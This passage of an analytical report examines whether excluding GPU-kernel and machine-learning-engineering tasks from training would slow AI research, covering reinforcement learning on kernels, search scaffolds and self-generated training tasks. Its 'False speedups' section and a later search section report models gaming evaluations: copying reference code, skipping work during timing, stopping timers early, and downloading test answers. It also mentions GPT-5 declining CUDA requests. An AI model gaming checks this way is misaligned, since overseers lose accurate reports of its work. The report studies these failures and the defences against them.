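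Dai and colleagues trained a much larger model, ByteDance's Seed1.6, which has 230 billion parameters. A language model made most of their 6,000 tasks by chaining up to five PyTorch operations. The agent could take up to 150 turns per task, with a terminal and a profiler, and 128 dedicated GPUs checked and timed its kernels. The reward was −1 for a wrong kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 for beating eager PyTorch by more than 5 percent, and 3 for also beating torch.compile by that margin. This stepped reward keeps the model from concentrating on easy tasks with large speedups. The agent trained with it beat torch.compile on 96.8 percent of KernelBench tasks, compared with 60.4 percent when the reward was the raw speedup.

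The first attempt at this training collapsed after 17 steps. The model was so unfamiliar with CUDA code that the model gave many tokens extremely low probabilities, and small rounding errors then badly distorted the ratio $\rho$ that controls the size of each update. The researchers solved the problem by first training the model to imitate its own successful attempts and similarly preparing a second network that predicts rewards.

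| Study | Model | What counts as a success | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | QwQ-32B | At least as fast as eager PyTorch, best of 16 attempts | 23% | 43% |
| Woo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | At least as fast as eager PyTorch on Level 1, best of 10 tries | 28% | 36% |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | At least 1.2 times as fast as eager PyTorch on Level 2, average kernel | 5.6% | 20.0% |
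| Dai and colleagues | Seed1.6 | Faster than torch.compile on all levels, best kernel in one long attempt | 27.2% | 96.8% |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods, and the choice of baseline alone makes a large difference. When Liu, Xu and colleagues used torch.compile as the baseline, the share of Level 2 kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast as the baseline fell from 25.6 to 1.9 percent for their 14-billion-parameter model and from 28.6 to 3.6 percent for GPT-5.

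The ByteDance result is still the best evidence that practice on kernels matters. In the same scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 beat torch.compile on 66.4 percent of tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on 69.6 percent, roughly 30 points below ByteDance's model. If their developers had left kernels out of training, that gap would suggest how much skill an exclusion removes. But neither company has published its training mix, and newer general models may have closed the gap. Cheng and colleagues also report that a small model they trained, with 9 billion parameters, matched or beat leading closed models on KernelBench in June 2026, in a comparison that included Claude Opus 4.7.

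### False speedups

Kernel tasks are easy to cheat on because PyTorch already contains a correct and fairly fast solution. Baronio and colleagues saw small models copy the reference program, or use error handling to run it whenever their own kernel crashed. Reinforcement learning then makes this cheating more common. If fifteen genuine attempts fail and one copy passes, the update strongly favors the copy, as it would any other rare success.

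Some tricks produce large measured speedups without making the computation faster. In an example from Liu, Xu and colleagues, the model wrote a kernel but never called it, and its program skipped the real computation in training mode, which was the default during timing. Woo and colleagues show a kernel that only copies data while PyTorch does the matrix multiplication. Cheng and colleagues warn of programs that send work to the GPU and stop the timer before the work finishes, and of programs that change the benchmark's settings.

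In the best-known case, the Japanese company Sakana AI published kernels from an automated system in February 2025. A user on X timed one that supposedly ran 150 times as fast as the original and found it was three times slower. Dai and colleagues cite the episode to explain their own precautions. They locked the checking and timing scripts so the agent could not edit them, blocked calls to PyTorch's ready-made functions, tested each kernel on five random inputs, and made the timer wait for the GPU to finish.

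A model can pass a check on the text of its code without writing a useful kernel. The developers of AutoTriton, an earlier model, gave no reward to code without the marker that identifies a Triton kernel, and the model learned to put the marker on kernels that did nothing useful. Woo and colleagues combined stricter rules with a language model that judges whether the kernel does the required computation. Under this check, the share of Level 1 tasks that AutoTriton solved within ten tries fell from 87 to 57 percent, and at Level 2 it fell from 94 to 1 percent. Models without special training on kernels also did badly. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B fell from 81 to 15 percent at Level 2, so most of its apparent successes had relied on PyTorch for at least part of the computation.

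Liu, Xu and colleagues instead recorded which kernels the GPU actually launched, and rejected any program that launched none of its own. By this standard, only about 10 percent of AutoTriton's Level 1 kernels were fake. Part of the difference probably comes from lazy kernels, which pass a check only for whether some kernel ran. In *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026), Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Huawei also reject kernels that only load and store data. They found that the usual tolerance for numerical errors let some wrong kernels pass, so they tightened it.

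Skipping these checks makes the training less effective. When Liu, Xu and colleagues trained a model without their launch check, it stopped improving after about 50 steps. Loose checks would also make it hard to measure the effect of an exclusion rule, because a model that had learned to cheat could score higher than one that had never trained on kernel tasks.

### How much faster kernels speed up AI development

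Suppose a kernel, or a group of kernels, takes up a fraction $f$ of a training run, and a model makes it $s$ times as fast. The whole run then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

With $f = 0.4$ and $s = 1.3$, the factor is about 1.10. Even if those kernels took no time, the other 60 percent of the run would limit the factor to 1.67.

The clearest published case from a frontier company shows a smaller gain. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, which searches for better code without training its model further, sped up an important matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini by 23 percent. This reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The formula implies that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of the run. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step in language models, by up to 32.5 percent.

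The speedups in AI companies' own tests are much larger. Anthropic's tests of AI research skill already included a kernel task for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and in the 2026 tests described earlier, Claude Opus 5 made a kernel 449 times as fast. A speedup that large is possible only if the starting code is very slow, whereas specialists had already tuned Google's kernel. If the kernel took up 5 percent of a training run, a 449-fold speedup would make the whole run only 1.05 times as fast.

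Tests that cover a whole training program avoid this limit. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos 5 sped up a small model's training by a factor of 69.61. But the starting code was probably slow here too. Neither result shows how much a model could improve the code a frontier company runs at full scale.

Making a training run 1.10 times as fast has about the same effect as adding 10 percent more chips. For a company whose computing power doubles every year, that equals about seven weeks of growth, and Google's 1 percent improvement equals about five days. In Cotra's simple model, where labor and computing power matter equally for software progress, 10 percent more computing power for experiments makes software progress about 5 percent faster. Gains can add up across kernels. Making ten kernels 1.3 times as fast, if each takes 5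 percent of the run's time, would make the whole run 1.13 times as fast.

The formula leaves out the engineers' time, which may matter more. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. New language model designs often need new kernels, and Cheng and colleagues note that these designs appear faster than chip makers can update their libraries. Baronio and colleagues say that an efficient version of FlashAttention for Nvidia's Hopper chips took two years. Until someone writes such a kernel, a promising design can look too slow to be worth pursuing. A model that writes one in a day lets researchers test more ideas at a realistic scale. No one has measured this effect, but it is probably the stronger reason to include kernels in an exclusion rule.

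### Uses outside frontier training

Most benefits of faster kernels are unrelated to building the next frontier model. Yu and colleagues argue that an AI system's speed and cost often depend more on the quality of its kernels than on the peak performance of its chips. If kernels take up 80 percent of the time needed to answer users, making them 1.3 times as fast reduces GPU time per answer by about 18 percent. Energy use per answer should fall by a similar amount if the chips draw the same power, though cheaper answers may increase demand.

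Scientists use the same techniques. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, used AlphaEvolve to make its learned models of the forces between atoms train and run about four times as fast. Google Cloud lists a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to generate GPU kernels for the largest class of supercomputers. It also mentions that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of its own models, which are far from frontier research.

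Kernels also affect which chips people can use. Developers have spent years tuning CUDA code for Nvidia's chips, and a rival's chip is much less useful until someone writes equivalent code for it. Cheng and colleagues argue that models that write kernels from scratch would make such code cheaper to write and leave customers less dependent on one supplier. They trained theirs entirely on Moore Threads GPUs, to write kernels in both CUDA and MUSA, the company's own language. Zhou, Liu and colleagues did similar work for Huawei's Ascend chips.

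More competition among chip makers would help ordinary customers, but every chip that becomes practical for AI also adds to the computing power available for frontier training. Companies with weaker chips gain the most from good kernels, so they have the least reason to join a voluntary exclusion. ByteDance, Moore Threads and Huawei have all published methods for training models to write kernels, and ByteDance and Tsinghua University released their 6,000 tasks for anyone to use.

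### Partial exclusions

The simplest rule would exclude every task whose reward depends on the speed of GPU code. A developer could apply it by reading the scoring program, and few cases would be doubtful. But customers and scientists would lose the benefits above, and the model could still learn about kernels from examples in supervised fine-tuning.

A good scaffold can also replace some of the training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen3.6-35B model step-by-step checks and a searchable library of documentation on Huawei's Ascend chips. With this scaffold, the model wrote correct kernels for 71 of 100 Level 1 tasks, up from 49, and for 34 Level 2 tasks, up from 7. In a separate experiment that also used the scaffold, a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 73 and 35. Training seems to have helped more on a benchmark designed for Huawei's chips, where the trained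 model wrote 68 correct kernels out of 95, compared with 51 for the untrained model with the scaffold. Training did not improve speed on Level 1, where 23 of the trained model's kernels were at least as fast as eager PyTorch, compared with 32 of the untrained model's. These results suggest that excluding kernels from training might do little to stop a model from writing correct ones. Training may matter much more for writing kernels that run faster than a good compiler's, as those of ByteDance's agent do.

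A narrower rule that excluded only kernels for training models, and allowed those for serving users, would not work well. Training a network involves a forward pass, which computes its output, and a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight. Serving involves only the forward pass, so most serving kernels are also useful in training. Every task in the ByteDance set requires a forward computation, so a rule against training kernels, read literally, would allow the entire set. Writing the two kinds of kernel also takes nearly the same skills, since the backward pass of a matrix multiplication consists of two more matrix multiplications.

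Restricting one programming language would fail for a similar reason, because anyone who wanted fast GPU code could ask for it in another language. Dai and colleagues could not test GPT-5 and its next two versions because the models consistently declined requests about CUDA. Whatever caused those refusals, Liu, Xu and colleagues were able to use GPT-5 to write 8,000 training examples in Triton.

The most promising compromise would exclude GPU kernels but permit other performance work, such as speeding up a database or a video encoder on an ordinary processor. This would teach part of kernel optimization, since tuning code for an ordinary processor also involves finding the slowest step, avoiding unnecessary data movement, and splitting large problems into blocks that fit in fast memory. It would not teach how to divide work among thousands of GPU threads or coordinate their use of shared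 memory. General programming skill evidently didn't take Cheng and colleagues' model very far, since early in their work it got almost no kernels right for several basic operations, especially variants of convolution, a standard step in image processing.

Practice on simpler kernels carries over to harder ones. Woo and colleagues trained one copy of their model only on single operations and another only on fusion tasks. The copy trained on single operations solved 23 percent of the Level 2 fusion tasks. The copy trained on fusion tasks solved 16 percent, probably because it succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. A rule that excluded only complicated kernels from training would therefore do little to stop a model from learning to write them.

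GPU kernels for scientific simulation are the hardest case. The rule suggested earlier excludes only code for training or running neural networks, so these kernels would stay in the training mix. But a kernel that simulates airflow runs on the same chips as a neural network kernel, and writing it takes the same tiling, fusion and profiling. Practice on simulation kernels would probably teach most of the skills the rule was meant to withhold. Excluding them too would make the rule more effective, but would directly harm science.

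Nobody appears to have measured how much a model would learn from any of these substitutes. A researcher could train three copies of one model, one each on ordinary CPU code, scientific GPU kernels and neural network kernels, and then compare the kernels they write with the output of torch.compile, under strict checks against cheating. Because feedback on kernels is quick, this would be one of the cheaper ways to test an exclusion rule.

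## Search at inference time without further training

An exclusion rule limits what a developer trains a model on, but not how much computing the developer uses to run the finished model. A search scaffold uses that computing to try many solutions to one task and build on the best ones, while the model's weights stay fixed. On one test, such a scaffold raised a small model's score about ten times as much as reinforcement learning on machine learning tasks did. On other tests, search made no difference or lowered the score.

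Suppose the task is to predict which patients will return to a hospital. The scaffold gives the model a description of the task and a short preview of the data, and the model writes a complete program. The scaffold collects three such drafts, runs each one, and scores the predictions on patients whose outcomes it held back. A logistic regression scores 0.71, a set of decision trees scores 0.78, and a neural network crashes. The scaffold then gives the model the crashed program with its error message, and the repaired network scores 0.75. Next, the scaffold prompts the model for one improvement to the decision trees. A new feature raises their score to 0.80, but a further change lowers it to 0.79, so the next attempt starts from the 0.80 version. When time runs out, the scaffold submits the program with the best score.

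The saved programs form a tree in which each program (a node) branches off the one it modifies. Without a tree, the agent has to keep its whole history in the model's limited context. Zhou and colleagues gave one of their trained 30B models more and more turns in ReAct, which has no tree. The medal rate rose until 30 turns and then fell, because the scaffold had to delete old messages and the agent often got stuck repeating itself. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold that avoids this problem by showing the model one program at a time, with a short summary of earlier attempts and their scores.

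### Choosing the next attempt

AIDE follows a fixed rule, first drafting a set number of starting programs. After that, if there is a broken program that it hasn't already tried to repair too many times, it debugs one, which it picks at random according to *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025). If there is none, it improves the best working program and asks for exactly one change so that the effect is measurable. This greedy search can get stuck if the best program so far is of a kind that has little room to improve.

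Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Master*, use Monte Carlo tree search, which also gives neglected branches a chance. Starting at the top of the tree, the scaffold repeatedly moves to the branch $v$ with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(v) = \frac{Q_v}{N_v} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_v}},$$

where $Q_v$ is the total reward the branch has earned, $N_v$ is the number of visits to it, and $C$ sets how much the search favors branches it has rarely tried. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the parent has had 10 visits. A branch with 8 visits and a total reward of 6 gets 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29. A branch with 2 visits and a total reward of 1 gets 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the search tries it next despite its lower average.

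The ML-Master scaffold gives a broken program −1 point. A working program gets one point for beating the best score so far, another for fixing a fault, and another for completing a round of improvements. The scaffold stops trying to improve a program after more than three attempts that improve it by less than 0.1 percent. It also shows the model notes from the parent program and parallel branches, so the model doesn't repeat attempts already made there.

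AIRA, from Meta, separates the rule for choosing a program from the ways of changing it. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) combined greedy, Monte Carlo and evolutionary searches with different sets of prompts. Their best combination raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6 to 47.7 percent. According to *FML-bench* (2026), the Monte Carlo version rates a program by its average score and rescales the scores so that the same settings work for every contest. *DrugSAGE* (2026) lists AIRA's four operations as drafting, improving, debugging and analyzing, and notes that AIRA varies the drafts from simple to complex.

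An evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and can combine two of them. AIRA's successor, which Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, present, ranks the $N$ programs in its population and selects the one with rank $r$ with a probability proportional to

$$(N - r + 1)^{1/T}.$$

They used $T = 0.2$, which gives the best of ten programs a 45 percent chance of selection, the second 27 percent and the fifth about 4 percent. The scaffold combines two programs 15 percent of the time and otherwise modifies one. Eight GPUs work in parallel, and each starts a new attempt as soon as it finishes the last. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which produced the faster Gemini kernel described earlier, as a similar evolutionary system.

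Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, add a penalty for slow programs to a Monte Carlo search. If $G$ is a program's score on a scale from 0 to 1, $t$ its running time and $L$ the time limit, its reward is

$$R = G \times (t/L)^{-0.07}.$$

MARS gives a program about 10 percent more reward if it runs in a quarter of the time of an equally accurate one. With this penalty on running time, 19.5 percent of the programs improved on the best score so far, compared with 16.1 percent without it. MARS also compares each new program with the best one, identifies which change made the difference, and records this as a lesson. Of the lessons it later applied, 63 percent came from a different branch of the search tree.

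### The same models in different scaffolds

Zhou and colleagues ran their models in several scaffolds before and after training them on small synthetic machine learning tasks, so we can compare the effects of search and training. MLE-Agent is the scaffold that comes with the MLE-Dojo benchmark. The first three rows of the table give medal rates, and the last two give HumanRank scores.

| Test and scaffold | 14B, untrained | 14B, trained | 30B, untrained | 30B, trained |
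|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench Lite, ReAct | 18.2% | 22.7% | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| MLE-bench Lite, AIDE | 27.3% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| MLE-bench Lite, AIRA | 9.1% | 22.7% | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| MLE-Dojo, MLE-Agent | 9.62 | 12.55 | 29.12 | 38.56 |
| MLE-Dojo, AIDE | 37.73 | 37.86 | 25.99 | 28.72 |

On MLE-bench Lite, the untrained 14B model won six medals in AIDE, one more than the trained model won in ReAct, but a difference of one medal could easily be luck. The difference is much larger on MLE-Dojo, where training raised the 14B model's score by 2.9 points in MLE-Agent, while moving the untrained model to AIDE raised it by 28.1. In AIDE, training added only 0.1 points, so leaving out the machine learning tasks would have barely lowered the model's score.

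Much of that gain came from producing more valid submissions. The untrained 14B model produced valid submissions for 17 of the 62 tasks when run in MLE-Agent and for 46 when run in AIDE. If invalid submissions count as zero and the extra valid ones scored about as well as the others, the extra ones account for a little over half of the gain.

The comparison was also uneven because AIDE had 24 hours for each task, while MLE-Agent had 12 hours and at most 15 steps. The feedback may have differed too. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) explains that users can replace the score AIDE computes for itself with the actual competition score. If Zhou and colleagues used that option, AIDE was searching for programs that did well on the same measure later used to grade them.

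The other results are much less favorable to search. AIRA cut the untrained 14B model's medals from four to two. AIDE left the untrained 30B model at three medals and lowered its MLE-Dojo score from 29.12 to 25.99. For the 30B model, training worked better than search on both benchmarks, and the trained model lost its entire gain on MLE-bench Lite when run in AIDE. One possible reason is that AIDE's fixed prompts stop a stronger agent from inspecting the data or testing a fix before it commits to a program.

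The measured effect of an exclusion therefore depends on the scaffold. On MLE-Dojo, excluding the tasks would have lowered the 30B model's score by 9.4 points in MLE-Agent but only 2.7 in AIDE. Anyone measuring the transfer ratio would need to test in the scaffold the developer would use, and ideally in several.

### Stronger models and the cost of a search

Scaffolds made a large difference to the leading models of 2024. According to Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 7.6 percent of the MLE-bench Lite contests on its own and 36.4 percent with the AIDE scaffold. Later scaffolds improved on AIDE. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on the full benchmark and got a medal rate of 29.3 percent with ML-Master, compared with 14.7 percent with AIDE, although the AIDE figure comes from a single run.

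Chen and colleagues made the cleanest comparison with newer models. They ran three scaffolds on all 75 contests with the same hardware, 24 hours per contest and three repetitions:

| Model | AIDE | AIRA | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.1% | 24.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.4% | 37.8% | 56.0% |

The older Gemini model running in MARS beat the newer one running in either of the other two scaffolds. If an exclusion rule set a model back by about as much as the gap between these two, a better scaffold could more than make up for it on this benchmark.

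The successor to AIRA, running Gemini 3.1 Pro on eight H200 GPUs, reached a medal rate of 72.2 percent on 30 contests after 24 hours and 76.7 percent after 72 hours. These contests are harder on average than those in MLE-bench Lite. Another scaffold, CobraAgent, reached a medal rate of 78.9 percent on the same contests in 24 hours with one GPU. But AIRA's successor placed higher on average against the human competitors, at the 81.5th percentile compared with CobraAgent's 72.7th.

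Language model fees are modest. In early 2024, AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo cost less than $1.50 for most contests and at most about $2.50. Chen and colleagues report $39.00 for AIRA and $60.50 for MARS over 24 hours, apparently per contest. A four-hour version of MARS cost $9.60 and had a medal rate of 28.4 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for AIRA over 24 hours. The chips can cost much more. Running eight H200s for 24 hours uses 192 GPU-hours, which cost about $960 per contest at the $5 an hour assumed earlier. A 72-hour search costs about $2,880.

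Adding computing to the same search brings quickly diminishing returns. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a curve to their results with Gemini 3.0 Pro. With $n$ GPUs running for $t$ hours, the average percentile is

$$P = 100 \times \frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973 \times \log_{10}(2.631t + 1) \times \log_{10}(4.854n + 1).$$

By this formula, Gemini 3.0 would need about 1,390 GPU-hours per contest to reach the 81.5th percentile, even with the best split between GPUs and time. Gemini 3.1 reached it with 192. The estimate is rough because it extends the curve well beyond the largest search tested, but it suggests that developers could make up for a weaker model more effectively by improving the design of its search than by running the same search for longer.

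### When search can replace training

Search works because it can keep partial progress. Suppose a good solution requires five improvements in a row, and each proposal has a 20 percent chance of being the right one. An agent that makes all five changes without checking any succeeds once in 3,125 attempts on average. A search that tests each proposal and keeps the good ones needs 25 proposals on average. The earlier example, in which a model without practice on the excluded tasks needed 22 independent attempts, may therefore overstate the difficulty of tasks that an agent can solve in stages.

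Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested how much it helps to build on earlier results. They used eight GPUs to generate solutions, each from scratch, and chose the best. After 72 hours this reached the 65th percentile, barely better than an evolutionary search on one GPU. The evolutionary search on eight GPUs reached the 76th.

Search at inference time requires scores that are quick to compute. When each program takes hours to train a model, a scaffold on a single GPU may test only 1 to 20 programs a day. The scores must also be reliable, because a search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. If 100 programs are equally good, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise above the average. Toledo and colleagues found that choosing the final program by its true test score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

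The newer Meta scaffold reduces this problem by scoring every program on the same hidden data and choosing the winner on a separate hidden set. Between 24 and 72 hours, performance rose from the 72nd to the 76th percentile with hidden scoring, but stayed at about the 56th when agents reported their own scores.

Agents also find ways to cheat during search. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, the same scaffold beat the best published result on 11, but a manual check found problems with five of those results. In one, the agent had downloaded the test answers for a set of finance questions and built a lookup table from them. A developer that relies on search would need people or well-protected scoring programs to catch such solutions.

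A second requirement is that the model sometimes writes working code, since the search can't improve on earlier attempts if they all crash. In AIDE, Llama 3.1 produced valid submissions in 27 percent of the MLE-bench contests and won medals in 3 percent, compared with 83 and 17 percent for o1-preview. This requirement could limit search in areas such as GPU kernels, where some models start with almost no correct solutions for certain operations.

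The results of a search also depend on the agent's judgment. In a contest about the magnetic properties of molecules, the newer Meta agent gave its model an additional quantity to predict, and the score fell. A greedy search would have dropped the idea, but the agent noticed that training had taken only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer, which won a bronze medal, and later refinements won gold. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the agent's strengths, but practice on machine learning tasks plausibly teaches agents to interpret experiments this way.

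Extra time can make up for some weaknesses in how an agent works. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared agents that could run code and fix errors within an attempt with single prompts that could not. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentile points after three hours to 2.3 after 72. Both versions used the same model, so this doesn't show that search can replace what a model learns from practice. The clearest evidence that search can't fully replace training is the Frontis-MA1 project described earlier, in which training improved results a great deal with the same search program.

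Kernel optimization probably suits search best among the excluded tasks, because a program can test a kernel quickly. On METR's RE-Bench, AIDE with o1-preview found a faster kernel than any of nine human experts. Across all seven problems, it was ahead of the experts at six hours, but they later caught up. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to AIDE's greedy rule, and note that it did badly on large codebases and on improvements that required several steps.

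Search is least suited to full-scale training runs, where testing a single idea can take weeks. Researchers can search on small models instead, but the best methods they find may not work at a larger scale. The searches would also compete with other experiments for chips, so an exclusion rule could slow research somewhat even where search can recover the skill.

### Gains that rules on models miss

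*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI governance relies too much on rules about models. Such rules assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing and data used to train it. Under a typical rule, the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and adds safeguards if it finds any. But users can raise the model's abilities later by using more computing on each task, by building tools and scaffolds around it, or by giving it resources that the developer lacks, such as classified data. A search scaffold combines extra computing with extra software.

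Goemans and colleagues are mainly concerned that testing before release will miss what users later achieve with a model. A scaffold costs little to build compared with a pretraining run, and once somebody publishes the design, anyone can copy it. They cite a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that performed on par with OpenAI's much larger o3-mini by combining its answers in a new way. They also expect complex scaffolds to help better models more, which would widen the gap between tested and achievable ability. The MARS results are mixed on this point. MARS's lead over AIDE was slightly larger with the newer Gemini model on the full benchmark but smaller on MLE-bench Lite, where the newer model had less room to improve.

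An exclusion rule is even more vulnerable to search at inference time than a rule based on testing the finished model. A test can at least include a good scaffold, whereas a rule about training tasks doesn't limit how the developer uses the model. The developer could comply fully and spend the computing it saved on search. It can also design the scaffold and the model to work together, which gives it an advantage over outsiders.

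Goemans and colleagues propose several additions to rules on models. Developers would test what someone with a given budget could get a model to do in a given time, and would repeat the tests as new scaffolds appear on public leaderboards such as MLE-bench's. Companies that build systems far more capable than the underlying model would share responsibility for the risks, especially in critical areas such as machine learning research. Cloud providers might check who their customers are and look for unusual patterns of use, though Goemans and colleagues acknowledge serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles.

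For a company that is speeding up its own research, the most relevant proposal is to regulate the organization as a whole. Under this approach, the company might have to conduct an extra review before running a model with much more computing power than usual or adopting a scaffold that unlocks new abilities. Monitoring by cloud providers would do little if the company ran its searches on its own chips. Anthropic's 14-day hold already covers search by a new model because it restricts the research itself, whatever scaffold the model runs in.

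Goemans and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, and that the most impressive systems use models at or near the frontier. They agree that rules on models remain necessary, but argue that cheaper gains let more people reach a dangerous level. Llama 3.1's results in AIDE support the objection, while the Gemini comparison shows how much a scaffold can add once the model is good enough. The second objection is that the alternatives are premature and could produce a patchwork of burdensome rules. Goemans and colleagues reply that governments and companies should start preparing the alternatives before rules on models have clearly failed.

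A developer that wanted its exclusion rule to slow research reliably would probably also have to limit automated search, for example by capping the compute its agents can use for experiments. Without a cap, the developer could also train its next model on the programs the searches find, which would put some of the excluded skill back into the weights.

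## Tasks and experiments that models generate for themselves

A model could still learn the excluded skill through training in several ways. A developer can train it on programs that a search finds. The model can write its own machine learning tasks and practice on them. A developer can also keep updating the model while it works on one real problem, such as speeding up a kernel. And when AI agents run experiments for a company's researchers, the company can train its next model on the logs.

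A rule that covered only the environments people supply for the training mix would stop none of this. A rule that covered every environment, regardless of who or what wrote the environment, would include the tasks a model writes for itself. To include updates on a single problem, the rule would also have to apply after the main training run. Even then, it would not cover work logs, because a developer can use them for supervised tuning without an environment.

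### Models that write their own tasks

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelZero*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to improve together at GPU kernels. One copy, the Proposer, receives a list of two or three PyTorch operations and writes a small program that uses them. The other copy, the Coder, makes five attempts at a kernel to replace that program. If a share $l$ of the attempts is correct, the Proposer's reward is

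$$1 - 2\,|l - 0.5|.$$

The Proposer gets a reward of 0.8 if two or three of the five kernels are correct, 0.4 if only one is, and nothing if all or none are. It loses a point for an invalid program. Its next assignments include operations from programs for which the Coder failed to write a correct kernel. The Coder gets 1 for a correct kernel, plus up to 0.1 for speed if at least half of its attempts at that program are correct. The two copies took turns training for 20 steps each, over four rounds.

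The table shows how often the Coder solved a KernelBench task on a single try.

| Language and task type | Original model | After imitation | After self-generated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, single operations | 6.5% | 70.6% | 75.8% |
| CUDA, fusion | 0.4% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| Triton, single operations | 0.3% | 69.4% | 77.2% |
| Triton, fusion | 0.9% | 64.9% | 72.5% |

Most of the improvement came before the model generated any tasks. A much larger OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote solutions to about 72,000 published kernel tasks, and the Coder learned to imitate the correct ones. The self-generated tasks then added 5 to 11 points. Some of that gain would have come even if the Proposer had stopped learning, since freezing it halfway through lowered the Coder's final scores by only 0.9 to 5.2 points.

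People supplied the original kernel tasks, a list of 442 PyTorch operations with statistics on which ones real programs use together, written advice on optimization, and the program that checks the kernels. In CUDA, the Coder learned to write correct kernels much better than fast ones. Only 2.4 percent of its attempts at fusion tasks in CUDA were both correct and faster than eager PyTorch, compared with 65.4 percent in Triton.

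In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model redesign the environment that generates its training tasks. The tasks are grid puzzles in which several characters must reach their goals without colliding or falling into holes. After each training round, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B read a breakdown of its failures and chose three settings for each of eight map sizes in the next round: that size's share of the puzzles, the density of holes, and how often a character would have to wait for another to pass.

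The model trained only on puzzles with two characters. On puzzles with three, it found valid paths 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 40.4 percent for a copy trained with one random group of settings and 14.8 percent before training. People wrote the puzzle generator, the reward and the tests, and the model could not change any of them. The method was also fragile. When the researchers gave the model a full description of the training algorithm and the reward, the final score fell to 38.8 percent, below the random-settings copy's 40.4 percent.

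Choosing settings for a training run is a form of machine learning engineering, and the model got better at it by practicing on puzzles. When Chen and colleagues had the original, untrained model choose the settings, the final score was only 45.2 percent. This is a single comparison on a toy problem, but it suggests that an exclusion rule would not fully prevent a model from learning to design its own training.

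Self-play on software needs less human input. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter model at Meta only code repositories in working sandboxes. In one role, the model breaks the code, works out how to run the tests, and weakens them to hide the bug. In the other, it sees the tests it removed and must repair the code. The reward for creating a bug is $1 - 1.8s$, where $s$ is the share of repair attempts that succeed, unless all or none succeed, in which case the reward is −0.8. If the bug fails a series of automatic checks, the reward is −1. Creating a bug that one attempt in eight fixes earns 0.775. Failed repairs leave the code broken in new ways, and the system turns these into further tasks.

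The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people have checked, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. It did better throughout training than a copy that practiced in the same repositories on issues and tests written by people. But people still had to tell the model what kind of bug to make. When people simply asked for a bug, it mostly changed single lines, which taught it little. It learned the most when they told it to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes.

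If a developer used this method on PyTorch or MONAI, the model would mainly practice ordinary bug fixing in machine learning code. To practice running experiments, it would have to generate data and a program that scores trained models. Language models can generate these too, as they did for the Kaggle-style tasks of Zhou and colleagues.

### Updating a model on one problem

The search scaffolds described earlier leave the model's weights fixed. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) combines a similar search with reinforcement learning on the single problem being solved. Its method, TTT-Discover, runs gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step, and updates a small adapter after every step. This costs about $500 per problem.

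Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but here only the best solution matters. The method therefore gives an attempt with reward $R$ the weight

$$w = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\text{mean}(e^{\beta R})}$$

and makes the attempt more likely if $w$ is above 1. Suppose three attempts have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and $\beta$ is 2. Their weights are about 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60. Standard training would leave the middle attempt alone because its reward is average, whereas TTT-Discover makes it less likely and concentrates on the best one.

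The researchers tested the method on a past competition to write a fast kernel for an operation used in AlphaFold. The best kernel took 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 5,390 for the best of 25,600 separate attempts by the untrained model. A further comparison separated the effects of search and training:

| Method | Best running time on an H100 |
|---|---|
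| Search and training | 1,203 microseconds |
| Search without training | 2,061 |
| Training without building on earlier solutions | 5,274 |
| Neither | 5,352 |

Search made the larger difference on this problem, and training added a good deal once the search was in place. In a second kernel competition, the method did not beat the best human entry. In both cases, people supplied the problem, a slow starting kernel and the scoring program. The method needs a score that varies by degree, such as a running time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave pass-or-fail problems to future work.

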